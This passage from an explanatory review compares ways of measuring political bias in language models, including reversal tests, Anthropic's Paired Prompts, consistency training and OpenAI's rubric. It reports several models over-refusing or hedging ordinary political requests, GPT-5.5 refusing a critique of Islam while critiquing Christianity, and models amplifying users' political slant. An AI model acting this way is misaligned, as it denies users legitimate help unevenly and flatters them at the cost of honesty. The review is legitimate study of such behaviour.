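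Among left-leaning models, only 48% of stances were stable. These models also took the right-wing side on 27.6% of topics, so a model's overall lean was a poor guide to its stance on a given topic.

Stability predicted how models responded to further training. Kabir and colleagues trained three Llama models on right-wing preferences. About 60% of the unstable stances became stable right-wing ones, while stable left-wing stances did so much less often. Most of the models they tested were small, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

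Arguments also changed the stances of the newer models in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. A one-sentence argument for the other side changed 45 stances, while reversing the question changed 27. GPT-5, for example, first answered that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, then denied it after reading a short counterargument. In total, 118 stances never changed under reversal, arguments for both sides or, for some issues and models, translation of the question. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five of the 24 issues and Mistral 7B on 19.

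The other 98 stances are more than noise. A person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument had a position before hearing it. If a model changes its stance in response to an argument, the stance is easy to shift, which matters to anyone relying on the model, but this is different from giving the same answer to a statement and its negation.

### Where this view parts from the reversal definition

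Both views count a reliable partisan as biased. They disagree about most other models.

| The model's behaviour | Reversal definition | Ceron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably takes the left-wing side on every issue | Biased | Biased, with a left-wing worldview |
| Agrees with every statement and its reversal | Unbiased | Unmeasured |
| Answers at random | Unbiased | Unmeasured |
| Reliably takes the left-wing side on half the issues and the right-wing side on the rest | Unbiased overall | Biased on every issue, with no left–right worldview |

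The mixed partisan in the last row resembles the larger models that favoured both the welfare state and law and order. Its left-wing and right-wing stances cancel out in Faulborn and colleagues' formula, but Ceron and colleagues count each one as a separate bias.

The two methods can also describe a model quite differently when it has positions on only some issues. Suppose a model reliably takes the left-wing side on 30% of the left-worded and right-worded statements and agrees with every version of the rest. Its total under the formula is −0.3, a mild lean to the left. Ceron and colleagues' tests would remove the other 70%, and the model would side with the left on every statement that remained. The formula measures how one-sided the model's answers are overall, while the tests pick out the positions it holds.

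Each method loses some information. With the formula, a total near zero can come from either moderate views or answers unrelated to the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with the Political Compass Test. Ceron and colleagues' tests remove the unrelated answers, but the remaining statements may not be representative. If a model reliably reverses its answers when statements about the environment are reversed, but rarely does so for migration, its score will mostly reflect its views on the environment. A larger model will usually pass the tests on more statements than a smaller one, so their scores may be based on different sets of statements.

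## Bias as unequal help or tone on mirrored requests

A model that agrees with both a statement and its reversal may be contradicting itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by reversing requests instead of statements. A model can write one speech for a tax rise and another against it without contradicting itself, just as a human speechwriter can.

*Mirrored requests* ask for the same task on behalf of each political side, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. The researcher compares the two pieces of work and does not need to ask what the model thinks. One essay may offer better evidence or carry more warnings than the other, or the model may write one and refuse the other. In software terms, this is an invariance test, in which changing the side should not change the quality of the help.

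Such differences affect people who use a model to draft arguments, even if they never ask for its opinion. The method also works on models that decline to give political opinions, whose refusals would leave a questionnaire with little to score.

### Why a strong stance may not be bias

Long Phan, Devin Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety argue in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that bias means uneven treatment. "Holding a strong stance does not necessarily indicate bias," they write. Someone who says "I hate cats" may not be biased against cats, because they may dislike all animals equally. A biased writer applies different standards to the two sides, for example by demanding more proof from one or adding caveats only to its arguments.

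Unequal help or tone on mirrored requests has been called *covert political bias*. Each response could be defensible on its own, and a user who reads only one has nothing to compare it with. In one example, GPT-5.5 received matching requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from abuse cover-ups to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a shorter, more qualified critique of particular laws and movements. A rule against attacking any religion might be reasonable, but the model did not apply it to Christianity.

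The cat example leaves out the person who hates cats and loves dogs, who does favour one animal over the other. Most political stances also favour one side, since supporting higher taxes means opposing the people who want lower ones. Under the reversal definition, a model that reliably takes left-wing stances is biased however fairly it treats its opponents. Phan and colleagues could call the same model unbiased if it scrutinised and helped both sides equally, much as a judge with firm political views can run a fair trial. The disagreement is partly about whether a model with open opinions is worse for users than one that seems neutral but does better work for one side.

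### Paired Prompts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a large test called Paired Prompts that uses mirrored requests. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the method and gives results for six models. The company released it in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

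The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, which cover 150 topics and nine types of task. In some, the user wants an argument or a persuasive essay. In others, the user wants a story, a joke or an evaluation of the evidence. A few types are closer to a questionnaire, because they ask whether the model would support something. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the responses on three measures:

- *Even-handedness* is whether the model helps equally well with both requests, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
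- *Opposing perspectives* is how often a response acknowledges the other side, through caveats or by presenting its views.
- *Refusals* is how often the model declines to help.

On even-handedness, the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic regards these four as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 (35%), Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%).

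Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, and it also designed the test and supplied the grader. Two competitors' models still scored slightly higher, which is somewhat reassuring. But Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's scores therefore reflect how it behaves on Claude's website. Its system prompt told it to treat political views even-handedly, and it might score lower without that prompt.

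To check its grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 score some of the same pairs. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

These agreement figures are less impressive than they look because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the human graders passed pairs at about that rate, their agreement was barely better than chance. This may be due more to the concept than to the graders, since a progressive and a conservative can honestly disagree about whether two essays are equally good. The model graders' agreement was clearly better than chance, but graders with similar training could agree because they share the same blind spots.

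The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. In an Anthropic check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one response was polite and neutral but never did the task, for example only remarking that the issue was complex. In others, both responses were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive. Llama 4's 66% therefore depends more than the other scores do on a strict reading of "even-handed".

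Anthropic also notes that the requests are mostly about American politics, that every topic counts equally however much voters care about it, and that the test covers only one short request and one response at a time. Fewer models pass when more features of the two responses have to match. Anthropic describes its own choice of criteria as a compromise and accepts that other measures of bias might give quite different results.

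*Poli-Bias* (2026) extends the method beyond American politics. It presents models with legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, and compares the differences in treatment with those on control pairs, since two responses from the same model always differ somewhat. Two Qwen3.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba showed the largest differences beyond the controls, partly because they often rejected a scenario's premise for one country and accepted it for the other. They did this in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

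Many countries have more than two political sides. *Polistemics* (2026) scores responses about several parties in Germany and the Netherlands and measures even-handedness as the gap between the highest-scoring party and the lowest. With good source material, responses about the German parties all scored between 94% and 99%. When a Qwen model had no information about a party's position, its responses about Die Linke, a left-wing party, scored 28 points below those about the others. A test that always supplies good source material would miss this unequal treatment.

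### Scores in 2026

Anthropic now includes Paired Prompts in its system cards, the reports it publishes when it releases a model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of each other on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three, and gave opposing perspectives almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. A small change to the grading shifted the scores of earlier models, so percentages from different cards are not strictly comparable.

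Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports an improvement over Opus 4.8, mostly on requests to advocate a position, such as persuasive essays. On these, Opus 4.8 had more often treated one side more fully or attached disclaimers to only one of the two essays. The improvement was largest without the system prompt. On Claude's website, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of responses, up from 59.5%.

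Phan and colleagues ran the public version of the test on several companies' models in May 2026, without Anthropic's involvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82%. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, although Grok 4 had scored 96% six months earlier. Anthropic had run that earlier test on Grok 4 with its system prompt and a different grader. Those differences may explain some of the 43-point drop, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

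### Separate scores for tone and help

Phan and colleagues also built their own test, which makes the same request about two subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Anthropic's pairs instead take opposing perspectives on the same topic. For each of 50 pairs of subjects, the researchers ask the model to describe both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong in turn. They word each request in five ways, from "Argue that..." to "Tell me how bad... Don't hold back!", which gives 1,000 pairs of requests. The method assumes that both subjects in a pair deserve equal treatment, which is debatable for some pairs.

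A model can help both sides but still treat them unequally in tone, so the researchers use two scores. For *Sentiment Consistency*, a grader model compares the rhetoric in the two responses, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words, selective evidence and stricter scrutiny of one side. It rates each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The score is the average rating over all pairs, expressed as a percentage, with higher percentages meaning more even treatment.

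The grader also records which side each difference favours, but the percentage does not reflect this. A model that favours the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half can score as badly as one that always favours the left. Under the reversal definition, the first model would be unbiased because its differences do not consistently favour one side. A low Sentiment Consistency score therefore shows that a model treats mirrored requests differently, but only the direction labels could show whether it is partisan.

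For *Helpfulness Consistency*, the grader scores each response separately as unhelpful (0), partially helpful (1) or helpful (2). It marks down refusals, heavy hedging, moralising and a lack of specific evidence. The result is the average score over all responses, again as a percentage.

Despite its name, this second score does not measure consistency, because a model that treats the two sides as unequally as possible can score the same as one that treats them identically. A model that gives full help to the left and none to the right averages (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, or 50%. A model that gives partial help to both sides averages (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, also 50%.

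A high average does limit how unequal a model can be. Let H be the average, as a fraction of full help. If H is at least one half, the gap between the sides is largest when one side gets full help. The other side then gets 2H − 1, so:

*largest possible gap = 1 − (2H − 1) = 2(1 − H)*

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores. Real gaps are probably much smaller, because models often hold back on both sides.

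| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Largest possible gap in help (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 57 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 97 |
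| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 10 |

No frontier model reached 50% on tone, and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 42.6% for tone and 86.8% for help, both higher than GPT-5.5's scores, and Grok 4.3 did worse than Grok 4.1 Fast on both.

### The two shortcuts

Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model could do well on either one in an undesirable way. A model that answers every request with caveats and a survey of both sides will be balanced but not much help. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, came close to this. Its tone score of 48.6% was higher than that of any model in the table before training, but it scored only 24.4% for help.

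The system prompt that Anthropic uses on Claude's website pushes Opus 4.7 in the same direction. Adding it raised the model's tone score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its help score from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed. With the prompt, the model gave more partial answers and fewer full ones.

The other shortcut is to adopt whatever slant the request has. Such a model gives full help to everyone, but the researchers expect it to score low on tone because each response is manipulative in the direction the user wanted. This expectation is less convincing, because the grader's instructions define "no bias" as symmetric treatment of the two subjects. A model that writes equally one-sided essays attacking each subject treats them symmetrically, so it may pass both tests. For example, on requests worded as "Argue that...", Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for help and 71.0%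 for tone, its best tone result on any wording.

Claude's scores also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for help when the user wanted an argument, but 38.9% on "Tell me how good..." and similar requests. Phan and colleagues attribute the low scores to a trained habit of refusing. But an argument written on request need not be the writer's own view, while "Tell me how bad Ronald Reagan is" invites the model to give its own judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions and to avoid unsolicited opinions. A response that follows this guidance could score lower for help even if Claude responded the same way about Obama.

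The two teams also value caveats differently. In Anthropic's test, a higher rate of opposing perspectives is better. In the test by Phan and colleagues, a brief mention of the other side is harmless, but a long one counts against the response. Phan and colleagues also report Anthropic's opposing-perspectives measure, but they treat it as a matter of style that has little to do with consistency. This is reasonable, because a model that adds caveats to everything can be as fair as one that adds none, and caveats are evidence of bias only when one side gets more of them.

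### Models that grade models

All these scores depend on language models as graders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that most of Anthropic's system card for that model was "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". He was writing about the whole card, not Paired Prompts in particular, but Paired Prompts also uses a Claude grader. A grader with a political lean might rate a slanted essay as neutral, and a second model with the same lean would give it the same rating.

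Phan and colleagues repeated their grading with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four models from different companies. Their trained model had the highest average with all four graders. They conclude that the ranking of models does not depend on the grader, but this holds only for first place. GPT-5.5 had the third-best tone score of six frontier models when it graded itself (38.0%) and the worst when Gemini was the grader (26.8%).

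However, graders did not consistently favour themselves. Claude gave itself the best tone score of the six, but DeepSeek also rated Claude best on tone, and Claude gave itself the lowest score for help. The large gap between the trained model and the rest is meaningful, but differences of a few points between frontier models probably are not.

Agreement among graders from four companies makes it less likely that one company's preferences explain the results, but the graders could still share a political lean. Checking for this would require human graders from both political sides, and the 85% agreement Anthropic found among human graders suggests that they would often disagree.

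### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues used these ideas to train a model as well as to test one. Their method, Political Consistency Training, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of response more likely. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts on political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses during training.

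Half the prompts are questions about how good or bad something on the left or right is. For these, the grader scores the response's helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the reward runs from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. A hedged answer in the middle of the scale gets a slightly negative reward.

The other half are neutral requests of the form "Tell me about...". To show the grader what slanted answers look like, Gemini first wrote two sample responses on each topic, one while acting as a secret left-wing activist and the other as a secret right-wing activist. The grader then places the model's response on a scale between these two *anchors*. A response at the midpoint earns 4 points for balance, a mildly slanted one earns 2 and a strongly slanted one earns 1. The grader also awards points for help, and the reward is the product of the two:

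*reward = balance points × help points*

| Response | Balance points | Help points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mildly slanted but informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken or unusable | any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the points prevents a model from getting a high reward through caution alone. If the points were added, a balanced but unusable response would get 4, the same as a strongly slanted but informative one. With multiplication, the unusable response gets 0, and an evasive response gets a third of what an informative, equally balanced one does.

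This procedure never compares a model's responses to the two sides. It trains the model to give full help in a neutral tone, on the assumption that if every response is helpful and balanced, the two sides will get the same treatment. That should work if the training succeeds on every topic. The procedure also defines "balanced" as the midpoint between Gemini's two imitations of an activist.

Training raised Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both scores are higher than any frontier model's in the comparison. Although the helpfulness score is an average, it is high enough that the gap between the two sides can be at most about 10 points, so the model helps both sides about equally.

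The comparison with frontier models is still a little unfair, because the researchers trained Qwen on requests much like those in the test. "Tell me how good..." appears in both. Results on tests with other formats are better evidence that the training worked:

- On Anthropic's Paired Prompts, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, and refusals fell from 4% to none. The rate of opposing perspectives went from 39% to 43%, so the model didn't become even-handed by dropping its caveats.
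- In a test of how many lives of one group a model would trade for those of another, the model's values became more equal. Before training, it valued people of different political orientations very unequally, by an average factor of about 28 relative to moderates. Training reduced this to about 5.
- In a test of policy preferences, the model chose between pairs of American policy proposals. On a scale where Joe Biden's simulated preferences are at −9.4 and Mitt Romney's at +9.5, it moved from −8.1 to −5.0.

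After training, the model helped both sides almost equally but still preferred left-of-centre policies, which supports the distinction between stance and treatment. Phan and colleagues don't regard the remaining preference as a failure, because they had targeted covert bias rather than the model's opinions. They also point out that the midpoint between the two parties is not necessarily what the public wants, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a randomly selected citizens' assembly instead.

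The researchers worry most that Gemini may play one kind of activist more convincingly than the other, which would shift the midpoint between the anchors and carry the error over to the trained model. To check this, they had a grader examine the anchors from four candidate models. In 94.4% of Gemini's pairs, the left-wing and right-wing versions differed clearly and in the intended directions. GPT-5.5 would have been a poor choice, because 55.4% of its pairs were almost or completely indistinguishable. Nobody has compared the anchors with examples that people wrote and labelled. The researchers also note that their topics are American or Western, and that they trained and tested the model only on single exchanges. They therefore did not test whether a user who reveals a political view in passing during a long conversation gets better or worse help afterwards.

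### Learning fairness from slanted examples

Political Consistency Training needs a grader that can recognise a balanced response. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, asked whether a model could become more even-handed when all its training examples were slanted. They propose telling the model what kind of evaluator each example is meant to please. Once the model has learned how responses vary with the evaluator, the researchers can describe an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training.

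The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses to 3,240 new pairs of mirrored requests in the style of Anthropic's test. Each response followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive profile, Claude gave strong responses to progressive requests and weak ones to conservative requests, and it did the reverse under a conservative profile. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on these responses in three ways: with the correct profile as a label on each example, with the labels shuffled, and with no labels. When they tested the labelled version, they told it that the evaluator would be "unbiased" and treat all perspectives with equal rigour.

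On Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the model with correct labels scored 64.8% for even-handedness. The version without labels scored 49.8% and the version with shuffled labels 49.4%, so the improvement came from the labels' content and not just from the extra text. The model with correct labels also refused less often and hedged more evenly.

It was still much less even-handed than the original Llama model, which scored 82.0% with the same instruction and no extra training. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through training on the slanted examples. The original model, however, refused far more often, in 8.7% of its responses compared with 0.5%. Harris and colleagues see the method as a way to limit the damage from flawed training data, which is a more modest aim than making a good model fairer. They also warn that the grader may have favoured a familiar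 style, because one Claude model wrote the training examples and another graded the results.

The experiment also serves as a check on Paired Prompts. The researchers deliberately trained the model to do better work for one side than the other, and its even-handedness score fell by about 32 points, as expected if the test detects unequal help. But the training examples included both progressive and conservative slants, so the lower score does not imply that the model moved left or right. The grader labels each pair of responses as favouring one request, favouring the other or consistent, and the score counts only the consistent pairs. A score of 50% could therefore come from a model that favours the same side in every inconsistent pair, or from one that favours each side about equally often.

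## Definitions of bias that use no reversal

Reversal tests compare a model's response to one political side with its response to the other. Researchers who don't use reversed statements or mirrored requests need another standard for judging bias. They have tried the centre of a political map, the opinions of a population, a written standard of conduct and the reactions of readers.

### Bias as a place on a map

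Many studies give a model a political questionnaire made for people and plot its answers on one or more axes. They define bias as the model's distance from the centre, and the direction shows which way it leans.

The best argument for this approach is that it puts models on the same scale as people and parties. A reversal score of −0.5 means that a model takes the left-wing side much more often than the right-wing one, but it doesn't show which politicians the model resembles.

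Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, placed 26 models on three such maps using the Political Compass Test and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8 Values. They entered the models' answers on the official websites, which scored them as they would a person's. Each model took each test ten times. On the Political Compass Test, about 96% of the models were in the libertarian-left quarter, and none were in either right-wing quarter.

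The results were highly repeatable. On most axes, differences between models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores, so chance differences between runs accounted for little of it. But every run used the same standard prompt, so this is not evidence that the scores would stay similar if the prompt were worded differently.

A bigger problem is that an axis may not measure what it is meant to measure. The Political Compass Test's vertical axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian, as does one of the axes in SapplyValues, but Sakhawat and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two across the models (0.05). The Political Compass Test's vertical axis was much more closely related to SapplyValues' separate axis for cultural progressivism (−0.64). A model that appears "libertarian" on the Political Compass Test may therefore just be culturally progressive, with no particular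 view about the power of the state. Even the two tests' economic axes had a correlation of only 0.55. Some of this disagreement may arise because the models are so alike, since correlations tend to shrink when scores vary little.

Barmettler built a map from politicians' answers instead of using ready-made axes. Before the 2023 Swiss election, 184 of the candidates who went on to win seats in the National Council had filled in Smartvote, a voting advice application. Barmettler took their answers to 67 of its questions and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of answers varies most. The first direction reproduced the accepted left–right order of the six main parties almost exactly. Barmettler then placed 66 language models on the map.

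All 66 models, from 27 families, were in one small region to the left of the average member of parliament. On the left–right axis, they varied less than the members of most parties did. American and Chinese models were in the same region, as were open and closed ones. A reversal score could also show that models are alike, but comparing their variety with that of a party requires a map that includes politicians.

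On the map, the average model was closest to two parties near the centre, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. When Barmettler instead compared the same answers question by question, the models tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, which are further to the left. The map leaves out a third of the variation in the politicians' answers, which may partly explain the difference.

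A model's measured bias also depends on where the centre is. On the Political Compass Test, the test's makers set the zero point. On the Swiss map, the centre is the average of the members who answered, and nearly a third of those belonged to the right-wing Swiss People's Party. After a different election, a model that gave the same answers would be a different distance from the centre.

A model's position on a political map may not predict its concrete decisions either. Barmettler gave eight leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. These models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the map did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although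 eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

Barmettler's main explanation is that left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties. A model that becomes more cautious when it reads about a specific bill will therefore agree with the left less often, even if it rejects right-wing bills just as readily. Reducing the answer options from four to two may also have affected the size of the shift.

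Questionnaires also work poorly when models refuse to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) object that most political tests force every response onto a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which hides refusals. They instead estimate how likely a model is to avoid a question, then estimate its leaning from the questions it did answer. Ordinary models often avoided political statements, which Wachter and colleagues argue casts doubt on earlier claims of partisan bias. They tested only GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, along with versions they had trained to be liberal or conservative, so the finding may not apply to current systems.

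Refusals still occur. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6% of the Smartvote questions, and Barmettler left it off the map. For models that refused less often, Barmettler scored each unanswered question at the midpoint of the answer scale. The overall result did not depend on the value used, but in general this method can put a model that refuses questions in the same place as a moderate one.

Finally, a single point hides differences between topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks models separately on each issue. On gun control, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.3 were among the most conservative, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the most liberal. On immigration, the models at both ends were different. These rankings compare models only with one another, so the most conservative model on an issue could still be left of the public.

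### Bias as distance from a population

If the centre of a map is arbitrary, researchers can instead compare the model with the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed the standard version of this idea in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they compared the probability the model assigned to each answer with the share of survey respondents who had chosen it.

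The comparison takes account of how far apart the answers are. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the public choose them in that order. The distance between the model and the public is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of shares into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. The score is then:

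*alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)*

A model that always answers "a great deal" has a distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so its alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always gives the second answer has a distance of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 and an alignment of about 0.73. The second model scores higher even though it gives a less popular answer, because that answer is closer on average to the public's answers. Only a model that spreads its answers in the same proportions as the public gets the maximum of 1.

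Santurkar and colleagues averaged these scores over all the questions and repeated the comparison for 60 demographic groups. The table gives some of the results for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model further trained with human feedback.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
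| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the trained model was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. But the trained model was further than the base model from every group in the table, including liberals. Santurkar and colleagues found that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it approved of Joe Biden over 99% of the time. Its answers were far more uniform than the opinions of actual liberals, and the researchers describe this as close to a caricature.

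The strongest case for this definition is that it captures differences a reversal test would miss. A reversal test would show that the trained model leans left, but not that its answers lack the variety found among real people on the left. It would also miss a gap that has little to do with party, which is that all nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was.

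Choosing which population a model should match is difficult. Democrats and Republicans disagree so much about guns that no model can match both, and a model that matches Americans may not match people elsewhere. Santurkar and colleagues also doubt that a perfect match is desirable, since a model that reproduced public opinion would reproduce public prejudices. They offer their scores as a way to find out whose opinions a model reflects, and warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

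A representative model can also be biased under the reversal definition. Suppose 70% of a country takes the left-wing side on every issue. A model that answers in the same proportions has a left score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and a right score of −0.4, so its total bias is −0.4. A model that treated both sides equally would score 0, but it would not represent the country. The two definitions agree only if the public is evenly divided.

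Later work has used votes instead of surveys. Barmettler compared the models' choices on the 48 referendums with the actual results, and found that GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 97.9% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 60.4%. Grok is one of the two models that rejected most proposals from both sides, so the reversal formula would give it a total close to zero, while the comparison with voters does show something unusual. Grok voted yes only three times, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched between 54% and 67% of the results.

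GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is harder to interpret, because the model may have read about the referendum results during training. Barmettler checked whether models did worse on referendums held after their release and found no significant drop. But the two models he gives figures for, Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, had only eight later votes each, so the check could easily have missed a real drop.

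Siding with the majority is also different from representing the public. The narrowest of these referendums was decided by 50.4% of voters. A model that always picks the winning side matches perfectly on that question in Barmettler's comparison, but Santurkar and colleagues' formula would give it an alignment of only about 0.5, because the model never gives the answer that nearly half of voters chose. Researchers who use this kind of definition therefore have to decide which population a model should match and what counts as matching it.

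### Bias as partisan conduct in conversation

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead looks for partisan behaviour in answers to the kinds of questions that users might really ask. A grader model checks each answer for five types of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- *User invalidation*: the answer dismisses the user's political viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
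- *User escalation*: the answer repeats and amplifies the political stance in the question.
- *Personal political expression*: the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- *Asymmetric coverage*: the answer emphasises one perspective where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one.
- *Political refusal*: the model declines to engage with a political question without a good reason.

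The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political angles: liberal and emotionally charged, liberal but calm, neutral, conservative but calm, and conservative and emotionally charged. On border policy, the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". The neutral one asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't protecting the border.

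OpenAI therefore varies the slant of the user, rather than of a statement as Faulborn and colleagues do. OpenAI expects a model's reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral whatever the slant, although the model may adopt some of the user's tone. This resembles an invariance test, but the five questions on a topic are not reversals of one another. In one set, the charged liberal question accuses conservatives of using "family values" to strip women of their rights, while the charged conservative question asks why young women are "brainwashed" against having children. These questions are about different things, so a fair-minded person would answer them differently.

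The grader, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate the behaviour it wants do not score zero. The practical target is therefore above zero, and a score of 0.1 is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a good answer.

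The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions. They showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, most often as personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation, and they rarely refused to answer. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI takes this to mean that the two sides influence the models to different degrees, but the liberal questions might have been more provocative.

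OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show any sign of political bias. Most responses in that traffic are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political responses.

OpenAI's rubric works best on a model that flatters everyone. Suppose a model agrees with one user that border militarisation is racist and with another that the country is being invaded. The reversal formula gives it a total of zero because it agrees with both sides. Under the rubric, both answers are biased because each one amplifies the user's politics. That seems the more sensible result for a product that millions of people consult separately, since such a model would push its users further apart even though it never favoured a party.

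On the other hand, the grader judges answers one at a time. GPT-5.5's responses about Christianity and Islam, for example, looked uneven mainly when Phan and colleagues put them side by side. OpenAI can compare average scores on liberal and conservative questions, which should reveal a large imbalance but could miss a small difference between two acceptable answers.

The rubric also depends on OpenAI's own judgement about which perspectives are legitimate and which reasons for refusing are good. OpenAI bases these decisions on the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The rubric also counts every personal opinion as bias, whereas Phan and colleagues think a model can hold a strong stance and still be fair.

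Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* to OpenAI and Anthropic using their own models as judges. He argues that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade their own work. His research with two colleagues also found that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. OpenAI's researchers seem to expect a similar gap, since they told Axios (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025) that the public probably perceives more bias than their tests find.

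### Bias as what readers perceive

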